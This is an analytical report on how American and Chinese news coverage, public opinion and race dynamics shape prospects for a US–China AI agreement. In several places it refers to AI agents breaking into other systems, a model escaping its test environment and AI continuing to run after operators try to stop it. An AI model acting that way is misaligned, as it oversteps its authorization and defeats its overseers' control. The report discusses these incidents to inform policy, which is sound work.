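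Unequal disclosure can skew the news even when newspapers are fair. Suppose AI companies in each country have ten serious incidents a year, and the American companies disclose six while the Chinese companies disclose none. Fair newspapers in Beijing and New York would both report six American failures and no Chinese ones. Their readers might conclude that American AI is more dangerous, although both countries had the same number of incidents. Censorship would widen the gap, since a Chinese reporter who learned of a failure might not be able to publish it.

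American companies are open only by comparison. Three days after the admission, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that others in the industry wanted a much fuller account. The Ministry of State Security's complaint about late disclosure was also reasonable, whatever the ministry's motives. The alert channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant for officials, so it may not give reporters much more information.

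Still, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and outside investigators have since published a good deal. EconoTimes reports that METR and Redwood Research, two American organizations that study AI risks, found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Such openness helps reporters in both countries. On 29 August, *Science and Technology Daily* returned to the subject, reporting on how defenders could limit the harm when agents work together.

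Unequal disclosure can explain why Chinese outlets write about American failures, but not how they frame them. For example, it can't explain *Beijing Review*'s claim about Chinese security technology. Finding out how much of the framing is bias would require comparing it with coverage of a similar Chinese failure.

The closest case is Frontier Security's accusation against the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *Global Times* dismissed the accusation as part of a scare campaign, although it had readily accepted that OpenAI's models went out of control. This looks like a double standard, but the evidence also differed, because OpenAI had admitted its failure while the claim about Kimi came from an outside firm.

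A better test would come if a Chinese company admitted that its model had broken into someone else's systems. If Xinhua then put both "China" and *shikong* in the headline, as it did with "US" and *shikong* in July, the charge of bias would look much weaker. The event would also test American newspapers, which could describe it as an accident at a company or as a Chinese cyberattack.

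## Does news coverage change what publics and officials believe about AI?

American experiments show fairly clearly that a single news article can change what people say about AI right after they read it. They don't show that the change lasts, or that years of gloomy or cheerful coverage explain why Americans and Chinese people answer polls so differently.

This question involves three claims: that coverage changes public opinion, that public opinion changes policy, and that coverage informs officials directly, whatever the public thinks. There is good evidence only for the first, and only over the short term.

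### What one article can do

The clearest test is an experiment that appeared in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 the researchers divided about 3,000 Americans at random into three groups. One group read a 426-word mock news article that promised better diagnoses, more efficient work and personalized teaching. Another read a 405-word article on the same topics that stressed the harm, for example that students might no longer learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's:

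| Question | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

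(The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error.)

The negative article had two to three times the effect of the positive one on general attitudes. Its largest effect, 0.80 points, is about 13 percent of the scale's range, which is a lot for one short article. But support for regulation, the attitude that matters most for international agreements, rose by only about 3.5 percent of the range.

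The true effects may be smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so members who would have rushed stayed in. The groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. Each article also made several arguments, so it is unclear which ones worked. Most importantly, the researchers asked their questions only once, immediately after the reading, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

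Shorter messages have much less effect. In a 2021 American experiment with one-sentence messages, 59 percent of people supported AI development after a positive message, 58 percent after none and 55 percent after a negative one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), cites this experiment as evidence that framing affects support. The results point that way, but the differences are very small.

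The effect also depends on the topic. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation, whereas the general article about AI's benefits had not.

Experiments have also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that it doesn't. According to the University of Zurich's summary, people remain aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. At least for readers, this is better evidence against the critics' claim of crowding out than any count of articles. The experiments didn't test whether politicians or editors can keep both subjects in mind.

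### Does race talk change minds?

The race frame has been tested properly, but not recently. GovAI, an AI governance research group then part of Oxford University, published the test in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Americans read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favor of spending more on military AI even if that worsened the race, and one in favor of cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

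Most of the articles changed readers' opinions very little. The exception was the Musk article, which reduced agreement with the statement on military spending by 27 percent. No article clearly changed support for cooperation with China.

This doesn't show that the race frame has no effect, because every participant, including those in the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore measured only the effect of additional race framing. A better design would have included a control group that read about Chinese AI without any mention of a race.

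GovAI also found that many Americans saw no conflict between cooperation and more military spending. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05), and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military spending.

More recent polls suggest that this is still true, and that the answer depends on whether the question forces a choice:

- In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most people considered American leadership in AI important, and people who knew AI better felt this more strongly. RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race.
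- In June 2026, 43 percent told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).
- In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that might hand China the lead.
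- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result and described a gap between leaders and voters. A coalition of artists' groups that wants stronger copyright rules paid for that poll.

So most Americans probably want both to stay ahead of China and to have safe AI, and will choose safety if a pollster makes them choose. The Change Research question suggests that mentioning China doesn't scare most voters away from regulation. But Change Research didn't ask a randomly chosen group of voters the same question without mentioning China, so its poll can't show how many were scared away.

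**Experiments in China.** Experiments on AI news are rarer in China. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang showed each of 635 Chinese adults a mock Weibo post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The posts were attributed to six kinds of source, including the government, scientists, AI companies and traditional media, and participants rated their trust in AI before and afterwards. Zhang has released the data for this study, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), with a description of the design but no results. Researchers could use the data to test whether Chinese readers believe a warning more when it comes from the government than from a newspaper, but not to measure the effect of a positive article, since every post described a risk.

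### What people in China, the United States and Europe say

The best recent cross-country comparison is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. They first asked how strongly people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a little lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in India and South Africa, where it was still well above the midpoint.

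They then used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented policies whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much each feature matters. Each policy aimed at either safety or innovation, left control to either the government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people chose policies aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and policies aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a 12-point gap. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

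| | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Leans towards safety, but not significantly | Government | National |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |

The last column is the most discouraging for coordination, because the public shows no preference for international rules in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Still, the questions were about international rules in general rather than a deal with a rival, and across the whole sample the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where countries need each other most.

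Questions about AI's overall value produce much larger gaps:

| Survey | Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| KPMG | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| KPMG | Willing to trust AI | 73% | 52% |
| KPMG | Intentionally use AI | 88% | 48% |

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports the Ipsos figures, which come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Asterisk also reports the KPMG figures on trust and use, and the legal affairs site Lawfare reports the KPMG figures on benefits and risks. The questions in the first two rows are nearly the same, yet the Chinese figures differ by at least 16 points. This may be partly because "products and services" makes people think of a translation app, while "AI" on its own can also suggest lost jobs or weapons.

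An essay in Asterisk argues that people can answer yes to such questions without being enthusiastic about AI. More than 24 million Chinese workers in the state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that they had to catch every "last bus" before it left. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone terrified of being left behind will also say that AI is useful and buy a course. This is a plausible reading of the polls, though the essay supports it with history and anecdotes rather than survey data. A survey could test it by asking separately whether people like AI and whether they feel they have a choice about using it.

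People also differ in which governments they trust to handle AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about this in 25 countries, none of them China. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

### Can Chinese survey answers be trusted?

Chinese survey respondents may not always say what they think. Truex (2025) describes two reasons in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*. People don't know whether the government will see their answers, and some treat a survey like a school exam and try to find the official answer.

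Researchers try to measure this with list experiments. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. Then:

share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages are 2.6 and 1.9, about 70 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and no respondent has had to say so directly. In one study that Truex cites, about 95 percent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but a list experiment put his support at only 65 to 70 percent. Other studies have found a much smaller difference or none.

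Opinions about AI are surely less sensitive than opinions about Xi, but the leadership promotes AI, so respondents can guess the official answer. If Chinese respondents overstated their approval of AI by 30 points, the most that the Xi study suggests, the Ipsos figure for China would still be above 55 percent, at least 10 points higher than the American one. The KPMG figure would fall to 39 percent, close to the American 35. Lack of candor could therefore explain nearly all of the gap in the KPMG survey, but not in the Ipsos survey.

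The choice of respondents may be a bigger problem. Most recent surveys in China use online panels, whose members tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Truex found that younger Chinese people skip sensitive questions no more often than people in Western democracies do, so online samples may be fairly candid but unrepresentative. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) is an extreme case. It surveyed 1,028 students at China's two top universities, and 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. The students gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, although one of the people who ran the survey recalled in an online discussion that none seemed worried about doing so.

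### Do opinions match the coverage?

At first sight, news coverage and public opinion match well. North American papers are more negative about AI than Chinese papers in the large comparisons, and Americans are more negative than Chinese people. Indian papers are almost as positive as Chinese ones, and Indians show only a modest preference for safety over innovation.

A closer look turns up several mismatches. Biały and colleagues cite a study of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers, 86 percent of which were positive about AI, yet Germans have one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also cite a study of Chinese state-aligned media in which warnings were almost entirely absent, yet support for regulation is as high in China as anywhere. And although left-wing and right-wing outlets describe different dangers, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's position between left and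 right had no effect on which kind of regulation they preferred. (That result covers all seven countries together, and Change Research did find that Republicans resist regulation more than other American voters.)

Even a perfect match would not prove that coverage causes opinion, because the countries differ in too many other ways:

- **Income and growth.** In a large survey that Biały and colleagues describe, people in Brazil, India and South Africa saw high benefits from AI, as people in China did. Those three countries have no Communist Party propaganda department. What they share with China is a recent history of development, in which new technology often made life visibly better.
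- **Trust in government.** People who trust their government to control AI can relax about it. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation, so this may matter less than one would expect.
- **Experience.** If 88 percent of people use AI in one country and 48 percent in another, they are judging partly from their own lives.

To separate these causes, researchers need data on each person's views of AI, news habits, income and trust. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers part of this, using a January 2026 survey that asked 9,000 people in nine places (including China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany) about AI and their trust in the major powers.

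Public opinion can also cause coverage. A commercial newspaper whose readers dislike AI has a reason to print what they already believe, and people choose outlets that suit them. Events can affect both opinion and coverage, as when a wave of layoffs makes people worry and gives reporters something to write about. In China, the government's worry about public opinion can determine what gets published. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites.

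One American belief does seem to come from the news. Three times as many Americans told Pew that China is more advanced in AI as said the United States is, though many weren't sure. The two countries were much closer in GovAI's survey, where 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent rated America's that highly. Few people can compare Chinese and American laboratories for themselves, and the leading models are still American. News about DeepSeek is an obvious possible explanation, but so are politicians' speeches, and the two surveys asked different questions.

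### From opinion to policy

The United States has looser AI rules than its public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans, while the EU's approach fits best. China's approach matches its citizens' preference for government control.

Public opinion and state legislation show some signs of influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, only 26 percent of American voters have positive feelings about AI, and state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. But bills are easy to introduce, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework focused on overriding state rules.

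There are two likely reasons for the weak link. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) point out that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, so politicians probably don't lose many votes over it. Policy may also follow the preferences of more influential people. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did.

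Chinese officials watch public opinion even though the country has no competitive national elections. The outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan is probably the best example in either country of public anger changing what officials worry about. But it spread mainly on social media, so it is evidence that public opinion influences officials, not that newspapers do.

### How officials use the news

Western reporters covering policy often report only the range of views held by officials and other powerful people, a practice communication scholars call indexing. The narrow debate in American news before the Gulf War is an example. If indexing holds for AI, American newspapers describe a race because officials in Washington do, and it would be a mistake to blame the coverage for the policy.

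Indexing probably fits coverage of China policy better than coverage of AI in general. Business figures had a much larger voice than politicians in the articles that Zai and colleagues coded, so for AI the "powerful people" include company leaders. These leaders also use newspapers to reach officials. Alexandr Wang, for example, addressed a newspaper ad to the president, with ordinary readers largely incidental. Transformer notes that the ad carried a QR code leading to a five-point plan for winning the race.

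Party media work differently. They transmit the leadership's line, so a foreign official can read them for clues about policy. American intelligence translated Chinese newspapers and broadcasts for this purpose all through the cold war. How much a clue is worth depends on how likely the article would have been anyway:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of the article if policy has changed ÷ chance of the article if it hasn't)

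A prominent warning about loss of control in *People's Daily* is stronger evidence of a change in government policy than a similar warning in the *New York Times*. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a Western diplomat thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing has decided to take loss of control seriously. If *People's Daily* had a 60 percent chance of printing such a warning after that decision and a 20 percent chance otherwise, seeing one should raise the diplomat's estimate to 75 percent. A Chinese diplomat with the same initial estimate about Washington should learn much less from a warning in the *New York Times*, which would print one in almost any month. If the chance of a warning is 95 percent after a policy change and 90 percent without one, the estimate should rise only to about 51 percent.

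Some items in party media are better evidence of official thinking than others. An expert's op-ed may be part of a debate that officials have not settled. A warning in *China Daily* is much weaker evidence, because the paper is aimed at foreign readers and the warning could appear whether or not anything had changed in China. And once editors know that foreign governments are reading for signals, they can print what they want those governments to believe.

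MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) uses statements by leaders and prominent figures, rather than newspaper articles, to conclude that China has signaled a willingness to engage since at least 2017. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an obvious reason to hope this is true. A more skeptical reader could point out that expressing a willingness to "engage" commits a government to nothing, and that a government that only wanted to look responsible would probably say the same.

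Officials on both sides can also misread foreign news by assuming it works like their own. A Chinese official used to party media may mistake a hostile *Washington Post* column for the administration's view. An American official used to a press full of competing opinions may dismiss a new phrase in *People's Daily* as another opinion, or assume that an angry *Global Times* columnist speaks for the Politburo.

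## By what routes could different coverage help or block an agreement?

News coverage could help or block an AI agreement by changing:

- what each government believes about the other's intentions
- how dangerous each government thinks AI is
- what a compromise would cost a leader at home
- what people on each side take the words of an agreement to mean

All four routes are plausible, but there is no good evidence that any of them has decided the outcome of a negotiation on AI. Coverage probably matters most when governments are already close to an agreement. Better reporting won't change the mind of a government that expects to gain far more from winning than from cooperating, and a government that is frightened enough of the risks will show restraint whatever newspapers print about its rival.

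### What each side believes about the other

A simple game shows why beliefs about a rival matter. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining their most dangerous AI research and racing ahead. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one side, on an invented scale:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

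Let p be the chance, in this side's estimate, that the other side will restrain. Then:

value of restraint = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, where p is the chance that the other side holds back, so p must be above 2/3. A government that prefers joint restraint to every other outcome will still race if it puts that chance at only 60 percent.

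Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence fits this description because it could end in war, in loss of control, or in a few people holding unchecked power, even in the winning country. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though. Katzke and Futerman's example gives 10 points for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for both racing and 0 for restraining alone, which puts the threshold at only 1/9. Nobody can measure the real payoffs, so the game is more useful for seeing which beliefs matter than for predicting what governments will do.

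Coverage of the rival's plans can change p, the estimated chance that the rival will show restraint. Suppose American officials put the chance of Chinese restraint at 75 percent, and a year of articles about China's race to superintelligence lowers it to 60. The United States switches from restraint to racing, although nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials then have good reason to lower their own estimate of American restraint.

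Reassuring coverage has the opposite effect, but it helps only if it is true. If China were racing in secret, an article that raised the American estimate back to 75 percent would lead the United States into its worst outcome.

### How dangerous each side thinks AI is

Coverage of the danger changes the payoffs instead. Suppose one side comes to see racing as riskier, so that racing alone is worth 2 and a race between both sides is worth 0.5. The value of racing falls to 0.5 + 1.5p, and restraint is the better choice whenever p is above 1/5, so a government this worried would hold back even if it thought the other side probably wouldn't.

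That may be too optimistic, because a rival's runaway AI would endanger everyone. If the payoff for racing alone drops by a point, the payoff for restraining while the rival races should probably drop by one too, from 0 to −1. The threshold is then 3/7, or about 43 percent, so alarm still makes restraint easier, but by less.

If the prize for racing alone is big enough, racing is the better choice however much each side trusts the other. If racing alone is worth 5 in the original game, the value of racing is 2 + 3p, and restraint would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, the model named in the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The "dominance doctrine", the idea that the winner could disarm everyone else, amounts to a claim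 that the prize is this big. Repeating it in news articles could therefore harm the chances of an agreement more than merely saying that China is ahead.

More detailed models give similar results. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They race when that risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

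They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. News about unreleased models, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, could help rivals notice cheating a little sooner.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states rather than firms. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and they measure the cost of that against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these outcomes:

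| Cost of losing control (benefit of a safe win = 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

Coverage of the danger could move governments from one row of the table to another. Coverage of the rival matters only in the middle row, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

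Roussel and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, polls and official actions from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that growing catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation, so this general result doesn't depend on their paper alone.

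### When only one public is alarmed

North American newspapers are gloomier about AI than the Chinese papers in the large comparisons. Suppose this coverage alarmed the American government and lowered its threshold to 1/5, while China's stayed at 2/3. If each side at first sees a 50 percent chance that the other will restrain, the result depends on how Chinese officials respond:

| Chinese officials' view | What happens |
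|---|---|
| American alarm is sincere and will lead to restraint, so p rises above 2/3 | Both restrain |
| They are unsure, so p stays at 50 percent | The United States restrains alone, China races |
| Racing alone is worth 5 | China races, whatever it expects of the United States |

The last two outcomes are unlikely to persist. Once American officials saw China racing, they would compare 0 for restraint with 0.5 for racing and start racing too. They would also trust China less. Alarm on one side can therefore lead either to an agreement or to a brief pause that makes the next agreement harder to reach.

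Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome, which they call "Subversion", when one country has a clear lead. The leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the follower sees an opportunity and races. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would be equally bad for both countries, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

The alarm also has to reach policymakers. Chinese readers can learn from their own media that some American AI researchers fear extinction, but a Chinese official who sees American policy stay looser than the American public wants has little reason to expect restraint. Conversely, Chinese official documents now treat loss of control as a serious danger, and an American government that dismissed them as diplomacy would miss a reason to expect more restraint from China.

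The best-developed Chinese theory of this problem points in a different direction. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), sorts relations between countries over AI by how severe a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, gets four types:

| | High risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | Joint control of the danger | Joint development |
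| Hard to identify | Racing and confrontation | Cautious separation |

Qi then argues that when two sides judge an easily identified risk differently, the side that sees less danger wants to cooperate, while the side that sees more danger protects itself. The two then struggle to agree on standards, information sharing and joint supervision. Qi's example is data protection, which worries the European Union more than the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' data to American companies, and the two sides agreed on a new one only after the United States had strengthened its protections.

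In the game, by contrast, the more worried side is more willing to cooperate. The two results are compatible because Qi's example is about sharing something valuable, while the game is about giving up something dangerous. An alarmed American government might well propose limits on superintelligence while also banning Chinese models from its offices. Chinese officials could easily take the ban as proof that the proposal was insincere.

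Qi's theory also suggests that specific reporting is better for cooperation than vague warnings. An article about how a model got out of its test environment makes a danger easier to identify, which favors joint control, while an article that says only that AI could destroy humanity makes the risk look larger but no easier to identify, which favors a race. However, Qi doesn't discuss the press and thinks identifiability depends mostly on the technology and its use. Qi supports the theory with selected examples rather than a systematic test.

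### The political cost of compromise

A deal that is good for a country can still be bad for the leader who signs it. Suppose that, in the original game, political attacks at home reduce a leader's payoff from restraint by half a point. The threshold then rises from 2/3 to 5/6. If the attacks reduce the payoff by a full point, restraint never leaves the leader better off, although the country would still benefit from an agreement.

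The evidence of such political harm in the case of AI is mostly anecdotal. For example, Transformer reported in May 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

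It is unclear whether these attacks harmed Sanders. They may have discouraged less secure politicians from appearing with Chinese scientists, but nobody has shown that. The hostility didn't rule out negotiation. Transformer mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report from the following week that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent.

The article's other anecdote is a remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai that America's AI Action Plan made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed person's complaint, which was about a government document rather than news coverage. Advocates of safeguards in China still had some success two months later, when TC260 published Framework 2.0.

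Coverage can also make compromise politically easier. If most voters prefer safety when a pollster makes them choose, reports about dangerous incidents could make it harder for an American president to refuse a deal. Compromise is easier for Chinese leaders because they can tell party media to present it as a success. The commentaries that blame "some people" in the United States, without attacking Trump, keep that option open.

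### Words that mean different things

Misunderstood terms can help governments reach an agreement but make it harder to keep. Both governments could promise to report serious "AI safety incidents", with *anquan* in the Chinese text. An American official might then expect a report about a model that had copied itself, while a Chinese official might expect one about a chatbot that spread a banned political message. If neither received the report they expected, each side could accuse the other of cheating.

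The terms for AGI could cause the opposite problem. A proposal to ban AGI sounds extreme but intelligible in English, while in Chinese it could sound like a ban on general-purpose AI, including ordinary chatbots. A newspaper that reported it that way could turn readers against the idea before the talks began.

Talks on autonomous weapons show that definitions can be an obstacle. Qi writes that countries understand "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons" so differently that progress on controlling them has been limited. In 2018, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would barely restrict them. This was hardly a misunderstanding. Governments sometimes choose a definition because it protects their own programs, and better translation won't resolve that kind of disagreement.

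Misunderstood terms probably matter least of the four routes during negotiations, because diplomats have interpreters and spend months arguing over single words. They matter more for journalists and legislators, who may see only a translated summary.

### The case that coverage hardly matters

There is a good case that newspapers have little effect on whether rivals reach agreements. Governments have intelligence agencies and don't need to learn about a rival from the press. They sign agreements that serve their interests and whose terms they can verify, and press coverage adapts afterwards.

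The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fits this view well. Soviet media were very hostile to the United States in the years before the treaty. In October 1985 *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a Soviet weekly, published the false story that the American military had created the virus that causes AIDS, and *Pravda* ran a cartoon on the same theme a year later. American conservative groups bought newspaper ads comparing President Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had appeased Hitler.

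But Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories.

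Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States gave up 846. These actions also reassured better than words could have. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can build trust through costly signals, as long as trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A friendly article in *Pravda* should have reassured almost no one, because publishing it would have involved almost no risk or sacrifice.

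Climate coverage is a closer parallel, because it involves the same two countries. *Between Nationalism and Globalism* (Huang and Liu, 2025) compared 438 *China Daily* reports on climate change with 1,071 from the *New York Times*, all from 2001 to 2020. The ten most common words for risk and danger appeared about 13 times per 10,000 words in the *New York Times* and 9 times in *China Daily*. *China Daily* stressed global efforts, while the *New York Times* stressed disputes and economic harm to the United States.

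Huang and Liu attribute the differences in coverage to the two countries' interests and the two newspapers' different roles, though they don't test this explanation. If they are right, coverage is more a result of policy than a cause of it. The history of the climate talks is also evidence against alarmed coverage having a strong effect. The United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement while China stayed in, even though the U.S. newspaper's coverage was more alarmed.

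The skeptics are probably right that interests and verification matter more than coverage. But the INF Treaty doesn't show that coverage has no effect, because friendlier media might have shortened the negotiations, which took six years and included a Soviet walkout. Both governments evidently thought the press mattered. American officials complained about the AIDS story, and in late October 1987, weeks before the signing, senior Soviet scientists disowned it in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

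A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI is much harder to inspect than missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must show enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that threaten a country's security. This is hardest for technologies like AI, whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are present throughout an economy. Katzke and Futerman are still fairly hopeful, since a project to build superintelligence would need energy, buildings and supplies that are hard to hide.

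Good inspections would raise p in the game close to 1, regardless of news coverage. If inspections of AI prove weak, governments will have to rely more on their impressions of their rival, and coverage could matter more than it did for missiles.

### What might help?

Glossaries, definitions and dialogues can help only governments that already see some benefit in a deal. They won't change the mind of a government that assigns racing alone a payoff of 5.

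**A shared glossary** would take little effort to produce and would mainly help with misunderstood terms. It could separate the meanings of *anquan* (accidents, attacks, loss of control and political content) and specify which of these an agreement covers. Nuclear diplomacy suggests that a glossary may not lead to a treaty. In 2015 the five officially recognized nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms. China led the work, but no nuclear arms control treaty between China and the United States followed.

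**A common definition of an AI incident** looks more useful, because there is now a practical need for one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the September 2026 summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. The officials who use the line will need to know what to report. A good definition would describe events rather than motives, such as an AI system entering computers without permission or continuing to run after its operators tried to stop it. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to decide whether the models were "rogue".

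The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Their navies met every year to discuss violations. A ship's captain can see a near collision, but a government may never hear about an accident inside an AI company. A common definition would therefore need national rules that make companies report incidents, and it would not help journalists much if the reports stayed secret.

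**Dialogues between scientists** could change what each side believes about the danger and about its rival. They have sometimes solved practical problems too. In 1986, American scientists working with an environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitoring on its soil. A similar AI project might let Chinese and American researchers test ways to check how a data center uses its chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums as a first step.

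The attacks on Sanders suggest a trade-off between private and public meetings. Private meetings protect scientists and politicians from accusations of helping the other side, but they don't change public opinion. Public meetings might change it, but they could also produce headlines that make compromise harder.

**Sharing safety research** requires the least trust, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a powerful AI system. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They argue that sharing ways to keep AI under control would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The main difficulty is that a method for making an AI system do what its operators want may also make it a better product or weapon, which is much less true of a lock on a bomb. Tests for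 dangerous behavior, such as deception or self-copying, would probably be safer to share first.

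## What has happened in talks between China and Western governments?

China and Western governments have discussed AI since at least 2023, but until 2026 they agreed on little beyond general statements. The most concrete result came in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By mid-November the two governments hadn't said publicly what counts as an incident or who will staff the channel. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the dialogue session due in November took place.

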